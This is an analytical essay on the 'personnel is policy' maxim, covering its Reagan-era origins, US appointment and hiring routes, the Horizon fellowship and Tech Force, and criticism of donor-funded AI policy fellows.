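# "Personnel is policy" as a rationale for AI governance careers in government

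## What "personnel is policy" means and how US government posts are filled

"Personnel is policy" is the claim that the people who hold government posts shape what government does more than written plans do. American conservatives popularised this Washington maxim in the first years of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Organisations that want people who understand artificial intelligence to work in the US government now make a similar argument. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, recommends such jobs in *AI policy in the US government*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds fixed-term placements for technologists in federal offices and think tanks. Horizon argues in its recruiting notice, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), that government "needs people who understand" AI and biotechnology. Neither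 text uses the maxim itself, which is older and more partisan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science and technology policy, argues along the same lines as 80,000 Hours and Horizon.

### A complaint about Reagan's appointments

The earliest printed use in *Personnel is policy*, Popik's online history of the phrase, is from 27 November 1981. In a newspaper column, the conservative journalist M. Stanton Evans wrote that most of the Reagan administration's problems came from "an oft-neglected rule of government": personnel is policy. He wrote as if readers might already know the rule, so people in Washington had probably been saying it for some time.

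Evans had in mind a shortage of Reagan's own people. Reagan's conservative supporters wanted Jimmy Carter's officials out and did not want Gerald Ford's moderate Republicans back. But Popik notes that the conservatives had been away from power for so long that few had the experience the jobs required. Richard Viguerie, the publisher of *Conservative Digest*, complained in February 1982 that the White House kept looking for people who had worked in government before, which ruled out most Reagan supporters. Later that month he said that "you can't have Reaganism without Reaganites".

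Scot Faulkner, who directed personnel for the 1980 Reagan-Bush campaign, gave an insider's account of the fight over Reagan's appointments in *Personnel is policy* (Washington Examiner, 2016). He opposed Pendleton James, who ran appointments for the incoming administration and whose team held that experience mattered more than ideology. Hundreds of Ford administration alumni filled the shortlists, and Reagan loyalists called them "retreads". In early December 1980, Evans gathered about thirty conservatives under the code name "Inchon", after the Korean War landing behind enemy lines. By Faulkner's account, they toppled James's team and made it possible for real Reaganites to be appointed.

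Other accounts suggest that victory was smaller. Pfiffner writes in *The Office of Presidential Personnel*, a guide for incoming White House staff, that James went on to run the personnel office with the highest staff rank and a room in the West Wing. The Reagan Library also says James was in charge from January 1981 and recruited people "with proven commitment", which differs from Faulkner's portrayal of him. Evans was still complaining almost a year after Inchon. The clearer change was in who chose appointees. Reagan's advisers thought that Richard Nixon and Carter had left too many appointments to their cabinet secretaries, so the White House took control of all of them, including junior political jobs that department heads formally fill.

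Morton Blackwell, who founded the Leadership Institute to train conservative activists, listed "personnel is policy" as number 26 of the 45 laws in *The Laws Of The Public Policy Process*. Number 21 is "an ounce of loyalty is worth a pound of cleverness". In a 2020 piece for American Compass about Donald Trump's first administration, former congressional aide Rachel Bovard called the 26th law Blackwell's most quoted and wrote that the 21st shows how to apply it.

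### Loyalty and competence

The slogan leaves open what makes someone the right person for a post. It can be read as a call for loyalty, because officials who don't share the president's aims will use any discretion the job gives them to pursue other aims. It can also be read as a call for competence, since even officials who believe in a policy will botch it if they lack the ability to do the job.

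The people who coined and spread the phrase were mainly concerned with appointees' loyalty. *Personnel Is Policy* (Moffit 2001), which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published for President-elect George W. Bush, makes the fullest statement of this view. A disputed election had cut Bush's transition nearly in half, and a former Clinton official had suggested that the new appointees rely on career staff, who knew their fields. Moffit thought this would be a profound mistake because technical expertise "is no substitute for commitment to the President's policies". *Favorite Quotations*, an online collection, has the bluntest version, which it attributes from memory to the Reagan-era official John L. Ryan: "If the person is not with us, why are we even discussing him?"

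The argument for this is democratic as well as tribal. Voters choose a president and an agenda, but not the people who then steer the government, whom the conservative staffing group American Moment calls the "constellation of staffers." Moffit concludes that people who answer to the president should work out the details of a partisan agenda, and that giving the task to neutral civil servants would damage both their neutrality and the agenda.

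Moffit's case also depends on the premise that expertise is "amply available" among senior career officials, so the scarce thing an appointee can add is commitment. The argument for AI careers depends on the opposite premise. In rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich and Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, say that in technology the government often has the programme and the money but lacks qualified staff. If that is true of AI, the competence reading has force whichever party is in office. One more technically trained entrant would add little, though, if Moffit's premise held for AI too.

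Neither camp keeps strictly to one reading. Moffit wants appointees who are capable as well as committed. Bovard's model official is Robert Lighthizer, Trump's first trade representative, who knew trade deeply and had long agreed with Trump about it. On the other side, 80,000 Hours warns readers that most of their government colleagues will not prioritise AI safety and that keeping their own work focused on it may be hard. That worry is about aims, so the AI version of the argument also involves loyalty, though to a cause rather than a president.

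The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* (2025) uses a case from the patronage era to argue that politics need not crowd out expertise. In 1903 a committee of marine engineers recommended George Uhler to head the Steamboat Inspection Service. Uhler kept the post for nearly twenty years under both parties, while incoming presidents were still packing the Post Office with supporters. One case proves little about how often this happens, but the paper offers an interesting explanation, which is that the agency's design let experts claim it.

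### How a staff member's choice becomes policy

Both readings rely on delegation, in which a law or executive order sets a direction and leaves choices to officials. For example, Congress can tell the Commerce Department to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries, but officials in the department's Bureau of Industry and Security specify which items the controls cover and where those items may go. 80,000 Hours uses this example in *The US AI policy landscape* and says that much of a policy's effect depends on how agencies interpret and enforce it.

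Someone with authority, such as a member of Congress or an agency head, has to settle those open choices. Washington staff call that person their principal. Principals have little time, and 80,000 Hours points out that politicians cannot become expert in everything that crosses their desks and rely heavily on people they trust. So the staff do the reading, narrow the options to a few, recommend one and draft the text. The principal changes some of the draft and signs it, and the staff's wording becomes policy wherever the principal did not think to change it.

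Suppose an order tells an agency to test "advanced" AI models before the government buys them. Someone must define "advanced", and a threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover different models than one based on test scores. Someone must also decide who runs the tests and what happens when a model fails. The agency head may get a two-page memo with three options and half an hour to pick one. If the drafter overlooked or rejected a fourth option, the agency head will probably never hear of it.

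Under the competence reading, the risk is that a drafter who does not understand how companies train models might choose a threshold that is useless within a year. Under the loyalty reading, a drafter who dislikes the order might choose one that covers nothing. Bovard retells an extreme case of the loyalty problem: Gary Cohn, Trump's economic adviser, reportedly took a letter from the president's desk that would have ended the US trade agreement with South Korea. Cohn had no authority over the decision, but he could affect it by controlling what reached Trump.

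Staff have the most discretion where the text is vague and the principal has no settled view, and much less on a subject the president campaigned on. Lawyers, budget officials and rival agencies can also rewrite a draft before it is signed. 80,000 Hours concedes that one person rarely makes a policy alone. The mechanism makes it plausible that staff matter, but it doesn't show how much. Political scientists have studied that question mostly for presidential appointees.

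### Political appointees

About 4,000 civilian posts in the executive branch belong to political appointees, whom the president or an agency head selects outside the merit system and can usually dismiss at any time. Lewis (2024), a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, finds that the number has stayed near that level since 1980. Other developed democracies have between a few dozen and a few hundred. Pfiffner gives this breakdown for 2016:

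| Type of appointment | Posts | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential, with Senate confirmation | 1,242 | Cabinet secretaries, their deputies and assistant secretaries, ambassadors, US attorneys |
| Presidential, without Senate confirmation | 472 | Many White House staff, some members of boards and commissions |
| Non-career Senior Executive Service | 761 | Executives in the layer below the confirmed posts |
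| Schedule C | 1,538 | Aides at middle level and below in policy or confidential jobs, such as speechwriters |

Larger totals come from the "Plum Book", the list of posts that Congress publishes after each presidential election. Faulkner draws a figure of 8,045 new hires from it. But career officials hold a large share of the listed posts, as Moffit noted of the 2000 edition. By law, political appointees may fill at most 10 percent of the Senior Executive Service across the government and at most 25 percent in any one agency. Senate confirmation also constrains the president, and Lewis cites estimates that key posts requiring it are empty 20 to 25 percent of the time.

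80,000 Hours considers appointee jobs more influential than career ones because appointees set direction, but says they almost always require affiliation with the president's party and turn over with each administration. Technical skill alone is therefore rarely enough to get an appointee job. Lewis finds that presidents place fewer appointees in agencies with scientific or technical missions because they fear visible mistakes there, so career staff probably do much of the government's technical work on AI.

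### The career civil service

Career civil servants get their jobs on merit and stay when administrations change. Congress set up this system in 1883, after a scandal and years of poor performance under a "spoils system" in which the winning party handed out even low-level jobs. Party membership is not supposed to count, which makes this the least partisan way into government. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 10 percent of staff in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices closest to the president, are appointees. The career staff there must advance the current administration's policies whatever they think of them.

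Agencies often take six to nine months to fill a critical technical post, according to Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot. For 90 percent of openings, human resources staff with no background in the subject judge the applicants, largely by comparing résumés with the job description and accepting applicants' ratings of their own skills. About half of the postings on the government's main hiring site lead to a hire. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a post with real influence takes so long.

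The protection that lets career officials outlast a president has also weakened. In January 2025 Trump ordered a new category for career posts that influence policy. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is in charge of federal employment rules, describes it in *Schedule Policy/Career*. OPM's final rule (2026) keeps these posts as "career jobs filled on a nonpartisan basis" but lets agencies dismiss staff at will, for reasons that include "intentionally subverting Presidential directives". In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 senior civil servants into the category (Hsu, 2026, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*). On paper, hiring for these posts still follows the competence reading, but the dismissal rules make room for the loyalty reading.

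The courts have begun to set limits. In October 2026, the federal district judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the main civil service statute usurps presidential power, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The case concerned firings that the administration based directly on Article II of the Constitution, so the ruling does not by itself restore protection to the 8,000.

### Congressional staff

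Almost everyone who works for Congress is a political hire, as Moffit observes, apart from the staff of specialised bodies such as the Congressional Budget Office. Personal staff work for one member, and their work ranges from helping constituents with problems to covering a set of policy areas. Committee staff specialise and draft more of the legislation. 80,000 Hours rates committee jobs as more influential on AI and harder to get, and describes a common path that starts in the office of a member who is active on AI.

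These jobs often require only a bachelor's degree, and promotion can be quick. They are nearly always partisan. Staff pick a party early and rarely switch, and they have more influence when their party holds the majority.

### Placed fellows

A placed fellow works in a government office or think tank for a fixed term through an outside programme, which often pays the salary. Horizon offers one to two years of funding, according to a notice at Rutgers, and has placed fellows in the White House, the Departments of Commerce and War, and Senate committees, among other offices. For the group starting in summer 2027, the base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, who serve six months, and $130,000 for fellows, who serve twelve. Senior fellows get $190,000 or more. Fellowships appeal to newcomers because they are quicker to enter, avoiding many of the hurdles of ordinary federal hiring.

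In the executive branch, one legal basis for such an arrangement is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a state or local government, a university or a qualifying nonprofit for up to two years, extendable by two more. The employee can stay on the home organisation's payroll, and the two employers agree in writing how to divide the cost, so a nonprofit can pay the entire salary of someone working under an agency's supervision. The agency gains a full-time specialist without a competitive hiring process. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), lists this cost-sharing as one of three promising ways to bring outside AI talent into government quickly in a crisis, though it sees significant limitations in all three.

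The Act does not cover congressional committees or members' offices, which take fellows under House and Senate rules. A fellow in a member's office works for that member's side, even with outside funding. 80,000 Hours warns that earlier ties to one party, even a donation, can shut a person out of many jobs with the other.

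## The case for placing technically informed people in government

The organisations that recruit people into AI policy think the civil service lacks the experts it needs, whereas Moffit assumed it had them. They think much of the harm from this shortage comes after politicians have agreed to act.

### Implementation as the bottleneck

In its career review, 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. It warns that public demand for regulation doesn't guarantee useful regulation, and gives the opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 with broad public support. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022. 80,000 Hours concludes that implementation, which it says includes drafting sound legal language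 and handling disputes between agencies, "is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas".

The opioid case fits that conclusion only loosely. Congress targeted the wrong part of the problem. That was a failure of foresight as much as of implementation, and 80,000 Hours doesn't show that better-informed staff would have led Congress to choose a different target.

US export controls on AI chips make a better example, because one number largely decided what the rule did. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The main chip control applied only to chips that met two conditions at once:

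- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- It scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

Nvidia's A100, a chip that many companies used to train large models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it.

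The bureau tested connection speed because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections delay the whole group. But a manufacturer can lower that speed without reducing the chip's processing power. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's processing power and connections that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and made a score of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a test of processing power relative to chip area, which covered some smaller chips.

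| Chip | Connection speed | Processing score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | Not covered | Covered |

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

The White House wanted to keep the most capable AI chips out of China throughout this period, but the bureau's choice of test determined whether Chinese companies could buy A100-level processing power for another year. This is good evidence that technical details determine a policy's effects, but much weaker evidence that one more technologist would have improved the rule. The officials who wrote the 2022 version knew enough to see why connections between chips matter. They may even have foreseen something like the A800 and accepted the risk to keep the rule narrow. Another hire might have chosen a better test,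 chosen the same one, or argued for a better one and lost.

### Being inside when the decision comes

80,000 Hours also argues that because decision makers lean so heavily on staff, "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference". In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, an interview with Schneider, Kumar Garg, who worked in a White House science office and is now at Renaissance Philanthropy, described how this happens. He said new staff discover that nobody has the answer, but they must produce a document in two hours. Then "somebody very important" presents its contents as their own view.

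Timing is the other reason to enter government early. In its guide to US AI policy, 80,000 Hours uses the term "policy windows" for short periods when an event makes action possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the 9/11 attacks, and it passed new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. When Covid-19 arrived, officials turned almost immediately to people who had spent years on biosecurity. Someone who starts working on an issue only after the window opens may be too late. The Covid example supports this advice best because it concerns whom officials consulted. The PATRIOT Act and the meat laws show that Congress can act quickly, but not that people already in government had more influence on the laws.

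80,000 Hours makes rough guesses about where a person can have the most influence. It favours committee jobs in Congress and appointee posts in the executive branch, and generally ranks the Senate above the House. It sees greater potential influence in federal jobs than in state ones, though one capable hire may have unusual influence in a state government with few technical staff. It lists the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Defense among the most promising places to work, but its career review says it has recommended few Defense jobs, because of the potential for harm there.

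80,000 Hours advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, which seems to conflict with the claim that junior people can make a big difference. It probably gives this advice because promotion is faster in Congress, where it thinks a strong staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. It makes exceptions to this advice for people who are already fairly senior civil servants or who have a strong record outside government.

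Even the quicker routes take time. Congressional interns spend much of the day answering phones, and 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to take jobs unrelated to AI if they would learn how policy works and whom to know. People who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years should look for shortcuts, such as a shorter degree or a fellowship.

### How Horizon recruits and places fellows

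Horizon's fellowship is one of those shortcuts. Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test, according to the 2027 notice reposted by Binghamton University. Horizon wants knowledge of a technology, which can come from work, study or serious reading, and doesn't ask for policy experience. It has taken historians and doctors as well as engineers.

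From January to March, the new fellows train remotely and part-time while keeping their jobs. They study how the federal government works, practise writing memos, and then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they decide which offices to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews, and most fellows get several offers. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, while the others can also apply to the executive branch or Congress.

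Horizon pays each fellow's salary plus $17,000 in place of benefits, and critics have objected to the donors who fund these payments. The host office supervises and directs all of the fellow's work.

In July 2026 Horizon was also recruiting for a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends people with relevant experience to executive branch offices as soon as possible. The programme applies the policy-window argument directly. Horizon argued that the newest AI models had drawn attention to security risks, and that the government had found "a consistent bottleneck" in its shortage of staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. Both are well above the regular programme's pay.

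Zwetsloot told Schneider that policy is "fundamentally talent-constrained work" and that he could not name a problem whose solution didn't include having many more people work on it. This claim is hard to test, because almost any problem would benefit from more capable people. Zwetsloot also runs an organisation that supplies them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that fewer than 1 percent of people who finish AI doctorates enter government, but that figure doesn't show how many the government needs.

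In the same conversation, Schneider raised a problem for the whole argument: whoever else had got a given job might have done it 90 percent as well, or better. He thinks the larger gain comes from finding a neglected topic and pushing on it, even in a job spent mostly reacting to events. On that view, a fellow's choice of topic matters more than having a technologist in the job.

Zwetsloot looks for both ambition and humility in recruits. Some are so sure of their preferred policy that they expect everyone to agree once they have explained it. He tells them to be patient, learn how the system works and compromise. Others are ready to do whatever the office assigns and can spend two years answering requests without changing anything. He pushes them to decide what they want to change before they leave.

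Zwetsloot said that staff work for elected representatives, who set the direction, so a fellow's role "isn't necessarily to make the world the way you want it". 80,000 Hours puts more emphasis on reducing risks from AI, because it advises people who want to do that. A fellow with either outlook could serve an office well, but the two would behave differently when the official they worked for decided that AI safety was not a priority.

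### What Horizon's numbers measure

More than 80 Horizon fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022, and Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement on MisuJob. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* puts the 2025 group at 27, citing Horizon's own review of that year. Horizon says more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

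These figures measure careers rather than policy results. A former fellow who works at the Commerce Department for ten years without improving any rules counts towards the 90 percent. "Policy" can also include a job at a think tank. Horizon selects applicants for their motivation to enter public service, so some of them would probably have entered it without the fellowship.

Founders Pledge interviewed fellows to assess the programme's effect, and all of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. This suggests an effect on careers, though Horizon had chosen and paid the people interviewed. At the time, Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, and everyone who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. An effect on policy would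 be even harder to establish.

### Changing how agencies hire

Fellowships let a few dozen people a year bypass the federal hiring system. The Institute for Progress has backed an effort to change that system. In 2025, it published the *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* with the Foundation for American Innovation and other groups. The playbook's website, rebuilding.tech, carries the chapter on hiring by Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot. Because they work for the Foundation for American Innovation and Horizon, the chapter is better evidence of what the Institute for Progress supports than of how it would argue the case itself.

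Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot attribute much of the problem to who screens the applicants. Human resources staff compare résumés with the job description, so an applicant who copies the wording of the advertisement can beat one who can do the job. The staff then apply the legal preference for military veterans and send the top three applicants to the hiring manager. A manager who finds none of them suitable has to start again. Some technologists never find the vacancy, because an agency may advertise a technical AI policy job under the title "IT Specialist".

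Their main remedy is expert-led assessment, which the government calls Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments and first tried during Trump's first term. Specialists who already do similar work help define the skills a job requires, then review résumés and interview applicants. Only applicants who pass go on the list the manager chooses from.

In pilots run by the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of the Interior, fewer candidates qualified, but the proportion of qualified applicants reaching hiring managers rose from 0 to 52 percent. Average selection time at Interior fell from 45 days to 16.

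Those are large improvements, but Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot don't say how many vacancies or applicants the pilots covered, and a starting point of exactly zero suggests that the number was small. They also report that the quality of hires improved, but give no measure of it. The 29 days that Interior saved are a modest part of the six to nine months that agencies often need to fill a critical technical post, and expert interviews don't shorten security clearances.

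Because the specialists' time is expensive, Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot want agencies to share lists of approved candidates, so that one round of interviews could fill dozens of jobs. In early 2024, OPM set a goal of 700 hires from 28 shared rounds, an average of 25 per round. Congress also passed the Chance to Compete Act that year, requiring agencies to prioritize technical assessments over applicants' self-ratings. Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot want Congress to require quarterly reports on whether agencies comply.

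The Institute for Progress also supports *Statecraft*, a newsletter and podcast about how officials get things done. It began as exit interviews with civil servants who had just become free to talk, according to the introduction to *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, its interview with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Such interviews are worth recording if much of the government's practical knowledge is held by particular people and lost when they leave. That idea is close to "personnel is policy", but neither the introduction nor the playbook's chapter on hiring uses the phrase.

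### The Trump administration's Tech Force

Scott Kupor, the director of OPM and a former venture capitalist, has also been a guest on *Statecraft* (*99.8% of Federal Employees Get Good Performance Reviews. Why?*). He shares the view that the government lacks skilled people. "This government has starved for talent," he said at a graduation ceremony for young federal technologists (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

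The administration has responded to the shortage with the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists to work in agencies for two years. At the launch, OPM promised to use "top private-sector talent" to advance American leadership in AI, and it named Adobe and Amazon among its private partners. The administration had shed more than 300,000 federal jobs that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025), so it may have caused part of the shortage itself.

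Officials in both parties share the diagnosis and many of the remedies. Kupor's recruiting methods included job postings shared across agencies and special programmes for technologists, both of which the Biden administration had used (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). In August 2026 OPM went further, telling agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and setting a goal that at least 33 percent of hires from outside government be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

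Supporters of the president's agenda describe the obstacles much as Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot do. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames burdensome hiring and uncompetitive pay, but also low prestige and diversity procedures. The institute wants Congress to authorise the Tech Force in law, and proposes a reserve of technologists who could help the government without interrupting their private careers.

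The Tech Force tests whether the government can recruit technologists in large numbers, and recruitment has been slow so far. OPM began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May it had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June and about 500 in mid-November, which Kupor described as "going really well", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the goal for the first group, but about 14 times the size of Horizon's 2026 group. The comparison somewhat overstates the Tech Force's role in policy, because its recruits are mainly engineers who modernise government systems. Few of them are likely to draft policies such as a chip threshold, although agencies also need engineers to carry policies out.

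Money and coordination are part of the difficulty. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* proposes that Congress give agencies specific funding for these hires, and that OPM match recruits to agencies so that agencies don't compete for the same people. Older hiring rules have also got in the way. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing people on board still took a long time even when the Tech Force supplied the candidates. In August Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security review programme for cloud software, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult for the Tech Force. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

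## Objections to the insider strategy and the replies

The insider strategy means trying to improve AI policy by working inside government or advising it. Much of the criticism of this strategy starts from the fact that private donors pay Horizon's fellows, while the government pays its Tech Force recruits.

### Who pays the fellows

Brendan Bordelon's 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, traced the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows to Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group.

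Horizon fellows worked in Senate offices that were central to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for his AI bills, and each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

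Bordelon found out less about what the fellows did. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. An aide at Senate Commerce said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research. Bordelon did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow.

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, objected that fellows should not work on any issue where their funder has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy had told fellows to expect both kinds of work. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Stretton concluded that the AI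 industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the board member had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. These are good answers to the suspicion that the funder wanted to make money, but they don't satisfy Stretton's wider rule, because Open Philanthropy plainly wanted the government to act on catastrophic risks from AI, which is a policy interest even if nobody profits. However, that rule would also exclude many ordinary fellowships. Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has long paid for fellows in Congress and has its own interest in how Congress treats science.

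Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that Horizon doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that it doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. The second claim is complicated by an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share "any particular worldview or affiliation". Together, the two statements describe a shared interest in a topic, which is weaker than a test of belief. Still, an advertisement like that attracts people who already take catastrophic risk seriously, so the fellows could lean towards the funder's view without any screening. Horizon's fellowship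 page no longer had the wording by the time of the investigation.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobbying group paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent. Disclosure is easier to defend than Stretton's ban because the office keeps its specialist and everyone else can judge the advice knowing who funds the specialist.

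Horizon's funding has changed since then, but it isn't clear that disclosure has improved. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. The article also named other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. Moskovitz and Tuna remained major donors: their foundation Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. (Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, shows only $3.9 million in total contributions for that year, so Horizon probably booked much of the grant in another one.)

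Tax filings for 2024 collected by Grantable show that Horizon received about $11.2 million through three donor-advised funds. Donors to these funds give money to a charity and recommend where it should go, and the filing lists the charity as the giver. Horizon may have found many new donors, or its old ones may have changed how they give. Horizon told the Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum, but that can't be confirmed from these filings. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked earlier what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy.

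### Present harms and future ones

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the network's priorities. She told Bordelon that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called the concerns about catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

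His better argument holds even for someone who takes those concerns seriously. He said that Congress has little patience for technology, and that there was a sense that "we get one shot" before it stopped paying attention. If so, a bill about future catastrophe takes the place of one about discrimination.

A spokesman for RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants and its own Horizon fellows, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. That is true of research, since a think tank can hire a second team, but less obviously true of a Senate committee with limited time on its calendar. However, the idea that Congress would have only one chance to legislate has held up poorly, since candidates of both parties were still campaigning on AI in the 2026 midterms. The critics also did not name a bill on present harms that had lost its place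 to one on catastrophe.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas, and he gave examples far removed from extinction risk, including auditing AI tools for equity. Raji worried more about numbers. She described the effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritises AI risk, as far better organised than the civil rights groups on the other side. She takes for granted that personnel matter. If they do, one remedy is for other funders to place people who work on bias and privacy.

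### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Raji feared AI licensing would lead to this because she expected only a few companies to be able to comply. Bordelon also documented how Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher in the wider network, promoted a licensing plan. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a rival philanthropic group, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. RAND said the draft was not final and its funders have no influence on its conclusions. Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, so the email isn't evidence of what fellows do, but it does explain why critics found the network secretive.

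Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and leave start-ups alone. Bordelon reported that many experts disagreed. Levine is right about small firms that never train a model large enough to need a licence, which gain from the arrangement, but the critics are right that a firm trying to become the next OpenAI has to get past a barrier that OpenAI did not face at the same stage. The companies were also split. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

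The political right later made the same charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Washington Examiner raised a similar suspicion about Horizon that year, reporting that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would let American customers buy top chips before foreign customers.

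American AI developers would gain from that bill and Nvidia could lose sales abroad, so a conflict of interest is possible. Banks's office did not respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. But many national security hawks want such controls for their own reasons, and a senator worried about China could easily have written the same bill without a fellow's help. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host organisations direct the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

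The suspicion that Horizon serves one party is weaker. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic offices. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025, as a Horizon board member, though the listing probably predates that job. Horizon's staff helped write the Foundation for American Innovation's hiring proposals. The two organizations also co-hosted a careers workshop in August 2026, according to Harvard career services' *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026).

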